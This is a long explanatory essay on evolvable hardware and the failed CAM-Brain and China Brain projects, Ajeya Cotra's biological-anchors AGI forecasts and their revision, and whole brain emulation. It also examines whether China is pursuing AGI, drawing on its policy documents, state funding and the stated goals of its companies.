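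The planned size of the brain follows from the geometry. The cube has 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells, and there was room for one neuron in every block of 12, which makes 1,152 neurons per module. An early design held 32,768 modules, or 37.7 million neurons. Later plans had 64,640, and

64,640 × 1,152 = 74,465,280,

usually rounded to 75 million. That is a count of places where a neuron could go. The chromosome could leave any of them empty, so a finished brain would probably have had fewer. In any case it was under a tenth of de Garis's original target of a billion.

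His schedule also slipped. In *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, a message from the project's early years, he expected the machine by the summer of 1998 and a design for a 10,000-module brain by the end of that year. Research on the machine did not begin until December 1999. According to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, the machine, which had 74.5 million artificial neurons, then won a Guinness record as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain". The record seems to have been for capacity, because those neurons had not been evolved into a working brain.

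Genobyte built four machines. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, and *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) contains his account of what happened there. Starlab agreed to buy a machine for half a million dollars, and it arrived in the summer of 2000. The air-conditioning was inadequate, and switching the machine on often cut the building's power. It ran well after a move to new premises, but Starlab never paid in full, so the colleague who had designed the hardware switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, and he had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab, but he had no obvious reason to understate how long the machine ran.

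Researchers did evolve single modules. De Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001), in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*, reported tests on the hardware itself and stated that individual modules would have to be good enough before anyone could build a brain from them. It is doubtful that they were. In simulations, de Garis and Korkin found that a module could follow a target curve fairly well, but only for a limited time, so a longer movement would need several modules used in turn. The brain was supposed to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, with 23 motors and hundreds of behaviours. The project collapsed before producing either a brain of thousands of modules or a kitten controlled by one.

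### The China Brain Project

De Garis tried again in China, and published accounts of the project differ because the plan changed. He and his colleagues announced a smaller version at a conference in 2008. By that October, when they wrote their six-month report, the budget had more than tripled. A 2011 book chapter by de Garis and colleagues gives the third version.

| Version | Budget (yuan) | Planned modules | Hardware for evolving them |
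|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2008 | 3 million | about 15,000 | one accelerator board, costing $1,500 |
| Report written in October 2008 | 10.5 million | 10,000 to 50,000 | three FPGA boards |
| Book chapter, 2011 | about 10 million | tens of thousands | a "Tesla" computer with Nvidia processors |

The last two budgets are probably the same sum, rounded in the later account. Both later accounts name Xiamen as the host, though some sources place the project at Wuhan University, where de Garis worked before moving to Xiamen. About 20 people took part, eight of them professors.

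A new kind of network that could take an image as input replaced the cellular automata. A picture of 60 by 60 pixels in three colours has 10,800 values, and each fed one input neuron. Connecting every neuron to every other would have required over 100 million connections, so the network had only some of them, and evolution changed both the connections and their strengths.

In its first tests, the team photographed six people from five angles each. To evolve a detector for one person, they used three pictures of that person and three each of two others. The detector recognised that person in the remaining pictures. The team also evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones, and the shoe detectors rejected faces about 95% of the time. These results suggest that the method worked on easy cases, but so few pictures provide little evidence of how it would cope with a crowded room.

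The team also tested whether a PC could run a whole brain fast enough. The PC could update tens of thousands of modules 25 times a second, but these were dummies with placeholder values, so the test did not show what a brain made of real modules would do. A first "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules was due after November 2008, followed by brains of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules in the second year. The project also had a "consciousness team", but the report left the description of its aims for later.

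The project relied less on evolution over time. The team had planned to evolve the movements of its robot, a French model called NAO, but dropped the idea after seeing the software that came with it. By 2011 they described the project as a hybrid of evolved modules, the NAO software and ordinary program code. They had also replaced the FPGAs with Nvidia processors of the kind that deep learning would soon depend on. The 2011 chapter still describes the complete brain as something that will exist "eventually".

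### Why it did not scale

A larger circuit needs a longer string. Thompson's circuit took 1,800 bits, one CAM-Brain module took 91,008, and the whole 75-million-neuron brain would have taken nearly six billion. Every genetic algorithm tries only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so length alone does not rule out success. But each trial gives only one number, the fitness, and the more bits there are, the less that number helps identify which ones to change. Backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, calculates from each batch of examples how to change every parameter to reduce the error, which gives it a huge advantage when there are millions of parameters.

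In 2002 de Garis predicted that quantum computers would solve the problem by scoring every possible string at once, making evolutionary algorithms largely redundant. But measuring a quantum computer does not reveal all those scores. The best general quantum search method takes roughly the square root of the number of possible strings in steps, which is still 2⁹⁰⁰ steps for Thompson's small circuit.

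Testing was the second difficulty. The CAM-Brain Machine could evolve a module in a second only if it could test candidates at electronic speed, by comparing their output with a target supplied by an engineer. Engineers had no target output to supply for abilities such as common sense. A robot's movement can be scored only after the robot has moved. If each trial took ten seconds, the 60,000 trials that one module might need would take about a week. De Garis and colleagues called evolution on the physical kitten "hopelessly slow" and turned to a commercial simulator, though they admitted that this went against the project's philosophy.

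People therefore had to do most of the work. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for an engineer to devise each module's function and fitness test, while evolving the module took about a second. At that rate, 64,000 modules would take one engineer 32,000 hours, or around sixteen working years. They estimated that a second-generation brain with a million modules would need roughly 250 engineers.

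Joining the modules was harder still. Human "brain architects" were to decide what each module did and how to connect it to the others, but the project had no tested method for this. Each module evolved separately, so its score did not measure how well it worked with the others. Small errors would also have added up. If a brain had 1,000 detectors that each responded wrongly 5% of the time, a single object would set off about 50 false recognitions.

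The field also depended on the XC6200 series of chips, made by the American company Xilinx. Thompson's chip and the CAM-Brain Machine's chips both came from this series. The chips could accept random bits without damage, and software could change a few cells without reloading the rest. Xilinx discontinued the series, and its replacement was less suited to evolution.

### What the defenders reply

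De Garis blamed the failure of the CAM-Brain Machine on money and personal quarrels, and maintained that the basic idea remained valid. The machine ran for only a month, too short a time to test the idea fairly, but even with faster hardware, the brain architects would not have known what to build. De Garis did not claim to be close to human-level intelligence. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Goertzel's website, he said that people still hadn't "a clue how the brain works" and that real AI would probably have to wait a decade or two for better brain scans.

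Thompson proposed making evolved circuits less fragile by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. The chips could run in parallel, so the extra tests need not slow the search. This is sensible, but it does not address the length of the encoding. He also argued that evolved circuits could use less silicon than conventional ones, though he conceded that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

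*Challenges of evolvable hardware*, a 2011 review by Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell, found that after almost fifteen years the field was still solving problems of the size that evolutionary computation had handled at the start, and that the results seldom competed with conventional designs. Haddow and Tyrrell were sympathetic to the field and wanted to redefine its goals rather than abandon it. Neighbouring work had produced practical successes, such as the antennas on three small satellites that NASA launched in 2006, which an evolutionary program had designed in simulation. But antennas suit this approach unusually well because they have a compact description and a clear measure of quality.

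### Evolutionary search in current AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same cycle to computer programs. Its changes to the code come from the company's Gemini language models rather than from random bit flips. An automatic test scores each new program, and the best ones go back to the models as material for the next round. Because the models are good at programming, far more of their changes are useful than random mutations would be.

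Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known general method. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Anyone can check the matrix result, but the efficiency figures are the company's own. AlphaEvolve also suggested a simplification to an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Unlike Thompson's circuit, this one had to pass checks that its logic was correct before the engineers accepted it.

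Researchers have also applied evolution directly to the parameters of language models. In an evolution strategy, a program makes copies of a model with small random changes, scores them, and adjusts the original towards the changes that scored well. Xin Qiu and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), used this to fine-tune models with billions of parameters. With only about 30 copies per round, they got better results on an arithmetic puzzle than with standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. This weakens the old assumption that evolution can't handle so many parameters. But the models had already learned language through backpropagation, and adjusting a capable model is much easier than evolving one from random strings.

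Evolutionary search is therefore speeding up mainstream AI, and neither of these results offers a separate route to AGI. A 1% saving in training time is small, although many such savings could add up. AlphaEvolve's method works best for a laboratory that already has a strong language model and plenty of compute for testing, so it is more likely to help the leading American and Chinese developers than to let a country that lacks both resources overtake them.

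## What do the brain and evolution imply about the date?

De Garis treated evolution as a way to build a brain. Other forecasters have used it to guess how much computation a developer will need to build AGI, based on roughly how much nature needed to produce human intelligence. An estimate of this kind, derived from the brain, a human lifetime or evolution, is called a biological anchor.

To get a date from an anchor, a forecaster projects how much compute developers will be able to afford each year and finds the first year in which it is enough for AGI. If AGI needed 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, and the largest run grew tenfold every two years, AGI would be six years away.

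The best-known attempt to answer this is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with about $20 billion, had asked Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, when human-level AI would arrive. TAI stands for transformative AI, a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People often quote her dates as forecasts of AGI, which is not quite the same thing.

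### Cotra's anchors

The lifetime anchor measures how much a brain computes while a child grows up. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity, so

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

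She doubted that anyone could train a transformative model with so little compute. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like. She therefore set her median a thousand times higher, "somewhat arbitrarily", at 10²⁷. She then raised it to 10²⁸, because if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built the model already.

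For the evolution anchor, she added up the calculation in all animal brains since the first neurons, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave most weight to three neural-network anchors. These assume a model that does ten times as much calculation per second as the brain and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The compute needed to train it is

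FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she estimated from existing models. The number of seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length, is how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for learning a new profession, since a trainer can't tell after a minute which of two models learns better.

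One of her own examples shows how the formula works. Suppose a developer wants a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumed a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, running at 10¹¹ FLOP per second with 3 billion parameters, and an hour of play per example. Her scaling rule, 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8, gives about 65 billion examples, so

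10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but cuts the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and perhaps engineers could do the same. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, and by this reasoning the game-playing model would have cost only about $2 million, so somebody should have managed it.

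| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Years after 2025, if runs grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 6 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% | 16 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 20 |
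| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – |

The first three columns are Cotra's and describe what a developer would need using the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* reports her assumptions for the other half of the calculation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Combining the two halves gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

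### A worked example

The last column of the table starts from a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what outside analysts estimated for the largest run of 2025. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If runs grow fivefold a year, closing that gap takes

log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log(5) ≈ 20 years,

which gives a date of about 2045.

Nobody could pay for this. Suppose the 2025 run cost $500 million. Even if compute became a million times cheaper, the limit Cotra allowed, the final run would cost 200 million times as much as the 2025 run, or $100 quadrillion. That is nearly a thousand times the world's annual economic output.

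Growth would have to slow much sooner. With prices falling as Cotra assumed, fivefold growth in compute means nearly fourfold growth in spending. Spending would then reach 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, around 2030. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also predicts that compute growth will probably start to slow in about four years. By 2030 the largest run would use around 10³⁰ FLOP, still short of every neural-network anchor, and closing the gap would require better algorithms and cheaper chips.

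The same 2025 run is 500 times larger than the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Google's language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had already passed that anchor by 2022, and nobody thinks PaLM was AGI. So with current training methods, matching the computation in a human childhood is not enough. A different method might still work with 10²⁴ FLOP, since a child learns with about that much. If Cotra's figure for the brain is about right, a shortage of compute would no longer explain a failure by the largest developers to match a child.

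### How the forecast has changed

Cotra warned in *draft report on ai timelines*, the post that released her report, that her numbers were "very much in flux". Within two years she had moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. The main reason was that she had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the automated researchers could then build the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the short horizons more plausible.

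In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that a system would outperform the top human expert in every field. In February, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looked for the original error in Cotra's forecast. He found that she had been close on spending and the price of compute but badly wrong about algorithms. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI because its builders would lack the narrow, well-defined target those researchers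 had. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic efficiency at the frontier improved about threefold a year, which means the compute needed halved in under eight months. Compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold for the two combined.

After five years of threefold annual gains in algorithms, a 2025 training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is about 250,000 times larger, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close that gap in just over five years. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result from a more careful calculation. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version,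 the date became 2030.

Alexander remarks that 2030 matches the current mood, but this is weak support because the people who share that mood have seen the same trends. Nostalgebraist, a blogger, had already argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, above all the continued fall in the price of compute, and that little work had gone into the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had also objected that the model was too confident because it used single values for the key growth rates instead of ranges. Both criticisms were sound, since an error in one growth rate moved the date by about two decades.

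### Is evolution a fair guide?

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so it may have used far more computation than engineers would need. Cotra agreed that engineers could do better. Ecology determined how many worms were alive, and a much smaller population might have served the search just as well. Survival also depended heavily on luck, whereas an engineer can test for the ability she wants. The program AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a high level with about 10²³ FLOP, less than Cotra's estimate for a single second of evolutionary history. Evolution had produced nothing that could play the game well after using that much computation.

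Others think Cotra's estimate is too low because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world they lived in. A simulated creature needs food, predators and weather, and simulating these could take far more compute than simulating a worm's brain. De Garis's group had run into this problem on a small scale with its robot kitten. Cotra accepted that her estimate might be too low, which is partly why she didn't lower the anchor to allow for engineers being more efficient than evolution.

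Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) raised a subtler problem with inferring that engineers must be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. Creatures who ask how intelligence evolved necessarily live on a planet where it did, so they would see a success in their own past whether intelligence arises on every planet with animals or on one in a billion. If it arises on only one in a thousand, the expected computation needed to repeat the process is 10⁴⁴ FLOP, not 10⁴¹, because most attempts would fail.

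Shulman and Bostrom didn't think this selection effect destroyed the evolutionary argument. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses and crows would develop impressive problem-solving along separate lines. That level of intelligence is therefore probably not a fluke. The same evidence doesn't cover language and science, which evolved only once. Philosophers also dispute whether our existence should itself make us favour theories on which there are many observers. If it should, it favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, and much of the selection effect disappears.

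The effect weakens the neural-network anchors least. They depend on the speed of a working brain, which we can estimate without knowing how likely evolution was to produce one. Current models can also handle vision and language, so engineers have already reproduced some of what evolution produced without rerunning it.

### Is compute the right measure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a machine would use compute so differently from a brain that we can learn almost nothing about the machine's consumption from the brain's. He also expected progress to come from new ideas that a smooth curve for "algorithmic progress" can't capture. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, but a graph of engine power would not have predicted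 the date.

His view has some historical support. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected a supercomputer with human-like abilities before 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but human-like abilities didn't follow.

This is less of a problem for Cotra's method than it was for Moravec's. She estimated what it would take to train an intelligent machine, using measurements of how real networks improve with size, rather than assuming that a machine as fast as the brain would be intelligent. Developments since 2020 have mostly favoured her, because larger training runs and steadily better algorithms have driven most of the progress and no wholly new approach has replaced neural networks. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably come well before 2050, since people would find a faster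 approach if the current one was going to take that long. He seems to have been right that Cotra's forecast was too late, but wrong about the reason.

### Copying a brain

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain and run a copy of it in software. In principle this needs no theory of intelligence, only an accurate account of the brain's parts and how they interact. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Researchers would have to scan the tissue finely enough to see every connection, turn the images into a working model and run it on a fast enough computer.

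The computing power needed to copy a brain depends on how much detail the copy must include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and expected $1 million to buy that speed in 2019. Their estimate rises to 10²² and 2033 if the electrical behaviour within each neuron matters, and to 10²⁵ and 2044 if the cell's chemistry does too. Even the lowest figure is a thousand times Cotra's estimate for the brain, because a copy has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it achieves. The 2019 date was too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer officially to reach 10¹⁸, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

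In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a conference in Oxford that his team could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He was already running the Blue Brain Project, which simulated pieces of rodent brain. He later won European Union backing for a much larger successor, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project are the two Lausanne projects in the 2020 census of AGI projects.

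Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 objecting to the Human Brain Project's management and its narrow aims, and the next year its board dissolved the three-man executive committee that Markram led. Also in 2015, Blue Brain published its best-known result, a simulation of a tiny piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, after spending around €600 million. It did produce detailed brain atlases, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-like circuits and personalised models to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. Much of this is useful to neuroscience and medicine.

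Brain mapping has moved faster. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A simple simulation built on that wiring correctly predicted which neurons control some of the fly's feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, an American collaboration, released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 500 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than that sample, and a human brain more than a million times larger.

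Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Researchers have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't reproduce everything the worm does. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is, how it changes with experience, or what the chemicals drifting between cells do. Late in 2025 an American and Japanese team simulated a mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku, but they built it from data on many animals, so it didn't copy any one mouse. Emulating a person looks decades away unless AI speeds up the research, in which case emulation would probably come after AGI.

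### The date and the country

Cotra's figures run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is too wide a range to fix a date. Astral Codex Ten points out that the forecast barely changes if you throw out every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The growth rates matter much more than the choice of anchor. With recent rates, the model puts AGI around 2030, and if spending levels off then and algorithms improve more slowly, the date could slip by decades. The anchors give a reason to reject the claim that AGI must be a century away for lack of computing power, but much less reason to trust any particular year.

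None of this favours a particular country. The computation required is the same everywhere, and the only national quantity in Cotra's model is the GDP of the largest economy, which sets the ceiling on spending. But the size of the requirement affects how many countries could compete. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million, which dozens of countries could afford. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $250 billion even in 2030, which probably only the United States and China could afford.

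## Is China trying to build AGI first, and by which route?

China could probably afford a training run that almost no other country could, but a forecast also depends on whether it wants one. The leading American laboratories openly say they are trying to build AGI. In China, the government, companies and scientists want different things, and Western analysts interpret the same plans and speeches in opposite ways.

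### What Beijing has written

The oldest evidence that China is racing to AGI is a phrase in the State Council's 2017 plan, which calls for a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, take this to mean that an early leader would use its AI to build better AI until nobody else could compete. CSET, where they work, gave the same reading a year later. But this is their inference. Business people use the phrase for any benefit of entering a market early, so a government that only wanted a large AI industry could have used it too.

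The Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, first used the Chinese term for AGI at a meeting in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the evidence in early 2025 as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points out that Party leaders stressed developing AGI when human-level machines were being widely discussed. The Skeptic answers that the term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", meaning any system that does several kinds of task. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained the term in the Skeptic's sense. The Party often uses such articles to clarify its announcements, so this is fairly good evidence of how it wanted officials to understand the term.

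Hannas and Chang reject the translation argument. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they say Pei Wang, a colleague of Goertzel's, proposed the Chinese term for the same idea as AGI. They have studied thousands of Chinese documents and find that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They were more cautious in a 2022 CSET report written with two colleagues. There they took the Chinese term to mean more broadly capable AI, which might or might not reach human level, and called the question of who gets to AGI first unproductive.

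The translation matters less since March 2026, when China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists AGI and general-purpose large models separately, so its drafters almost certainly meant different things by them. It is less clear how much Beijing cares about AGI. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention it, and the plan only encourages people to "explore pathways" towards it. By contrast, the plan demands "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all on semiconductors, according to Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

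### What Beijing has paid for

The 2017 plan led to an AI "megaproject" that spent about $300 million, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes went to dozens of small research projects. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000 processors.

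The Believer's best financial evidence is the Bank of China's January 2025 promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The sum is large, but it covers robots, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models, and state banks seldom fund speculative research. ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic wins the debate, at least on government policy.

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* cites it as evidence that Beijing wants adoption rather than AGI, because the official headline called for an "application-oriented approach". Qian cites it as evidence that AGI researchers are gaining influence, because the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor with his own theory of AGI. The headline is better evidence of policy, because leaders hear many lectures but choose the headline to tell officials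 what to do.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI in factories, hospitals and government offices rather than to build AGI, though he compared China's chipmaking programme to the Manhattan Project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke had made a similar case in The Wire China. They reported that most of the government's influential advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there.

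Beijing's policy on chip imports is better evidence of its views on AGI than most of the speeches. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing is unlikely to have done this if it expected AGI within two or three years and thought the winner would take everything, but it might have if it expected AGI in fifteen years and wanted to avoid depending on an American supplier.

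Some analysts still think AGI is a state goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 added AGI-linked targets to China's modernisation benchmarks, and that Beijing sees frontier research and economy-wide use of AI as supporting each other. This is a fair objection to treating a factory programme as proof that China is indifferent to AGI. But a state can pursue both AGI and industrial use while giving one far more money, and the known spending on AGI itself is small.

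Most people in this argument also have something to gain. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who want more cooperation with China, point out that American companies cite a Chinese race to AGI when they ask for energy infrastructure and lighter regulation. The CSET researchers have long urged Washington to create a national programme to monitor foreign science, which is easier to justify if China is secretly ahead in some field.

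### What the companies want

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it his company's ultimate goal. He argues that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Robin Li of Baidu is a sceptic, and has said that nobody yet knows how to reach that level of intelligence. ChinaTalk collected all four statements.

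Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that cares more about efficiency and customers. Qian thinks the list of believers is longer and growing, though she concedes that founders often have a sales motive. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before his company went public.

Stated goals may not matter much, because a company that only wants to sell a better programming assistant will do much of the same research as one that wants AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American laboratory would present that as a step towards AI that improves itself, and Qian argues that Western analysts miss such work because they look for the wrong words.

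Officials' scepticism is therefore a good reason to lower the odds of a huge state project, but a weaker one to lower the odds that a Chinese company builds AGI first. American companies reached the frontier without a government programme to build AGI. The state matters more if competing comes to cost more than companies can raise by themselves. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, by Chan's figures.

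### Would being first bring lasting power?

Beijing might change its mind if it decided that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically. A country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, by using it for tasks that matter and at a lower cost than the alternatives. The analysis identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

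- faster economic growth
- control over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- a large-scale loss of control over the AI
- political effects at home and abroad

The fourth could leave the country that builds AGI first worse off than the country that comes second. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the second country could still catch up in time to matter.

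Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view in a policy paper described in Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. The company expects the leading country to gain great economic, political and military influence, and thinks stricter export rules could give democracies a lead of one to two years. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it would benefit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors.

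The main question is whether having a lead helps a country extend it. Suppose two countries' AI improves tenfold a year and one is six months behind. The leader's AI stays about three times better by that measure, and the gap stays at six months. But if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, the gap could grow to a year and then to five. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers this unlikely and says that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt it. A Chinese lead would also be hard to keep if China continued to release open-weight models, because rivals could use each model as soon as its weights were published.

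The belief can drive a race even if it is false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" spread through the Biden administration after ChatGPT and led it to use chips as a chokepoint. RAND has modelled each country's decision by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived danger of hurrying. For example, if hurrying raised a country's chance of being first from 30% to 50%, it would be worth doing whenever a fifth of the benefit of being first exceeded the expected harm. On that calculation, a government that expects permanent dominance will accept far more harm than one that expects a six-month advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States instead make itself resilient enough to live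 with a rival's AGI.

By CNAS's reading, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley.

### Intelligence from robots

China could also reach AGI through an approach other than large language models. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western companies have invested so heavily in language models that they might struggle to switch if those models stopped improving, while China funds several approaches at once.

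Embodied AI, which puts the AI in a robot or another machine that acts in the world, has the most support among prominent Chinese scientists. According to Qian, Zhang Peng describes it as a loop. The developer first builds a model that can handle language and images and predict how the physical world will respond to an action. The model then controls a body and learns from the difference between what it predicted and what actually happens. According to CSET, Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu are among those who consider this the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI.

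Pursuing AGI through robots suits a country with many robot factories and too few advanced chips. That is a reason to take the approach seriously, but also to suspect some wishful thinking. Trials on a physical robot are slow, as de Garis's group found, but having many robots helps. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Running day and night, they would together gather nearly fourteen years of experience every day. But nobody has shown that such experience teaches a model to do science or write software. American laboratories are also working on robots and predictive models of the world.

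### How CSET counted the brain research

CSET's researchers have paid most attention to work that starts from the brain. Hannas and Chang divide it into three fields. Brain-inspired AI turns the brain's processes into mathematics that a computer can run, connectomics maps the brain's wiring, and brain-computer interfaces read the brain's electrical signals and turn them into actions. Hannas and Chang examined 561 Chinese papers and placed 352 in one or more of their categories for such work. They also counted 30 institutes that specialised in it, including one operating since 2009 in Xiamen, where de Garis had his laboratory.

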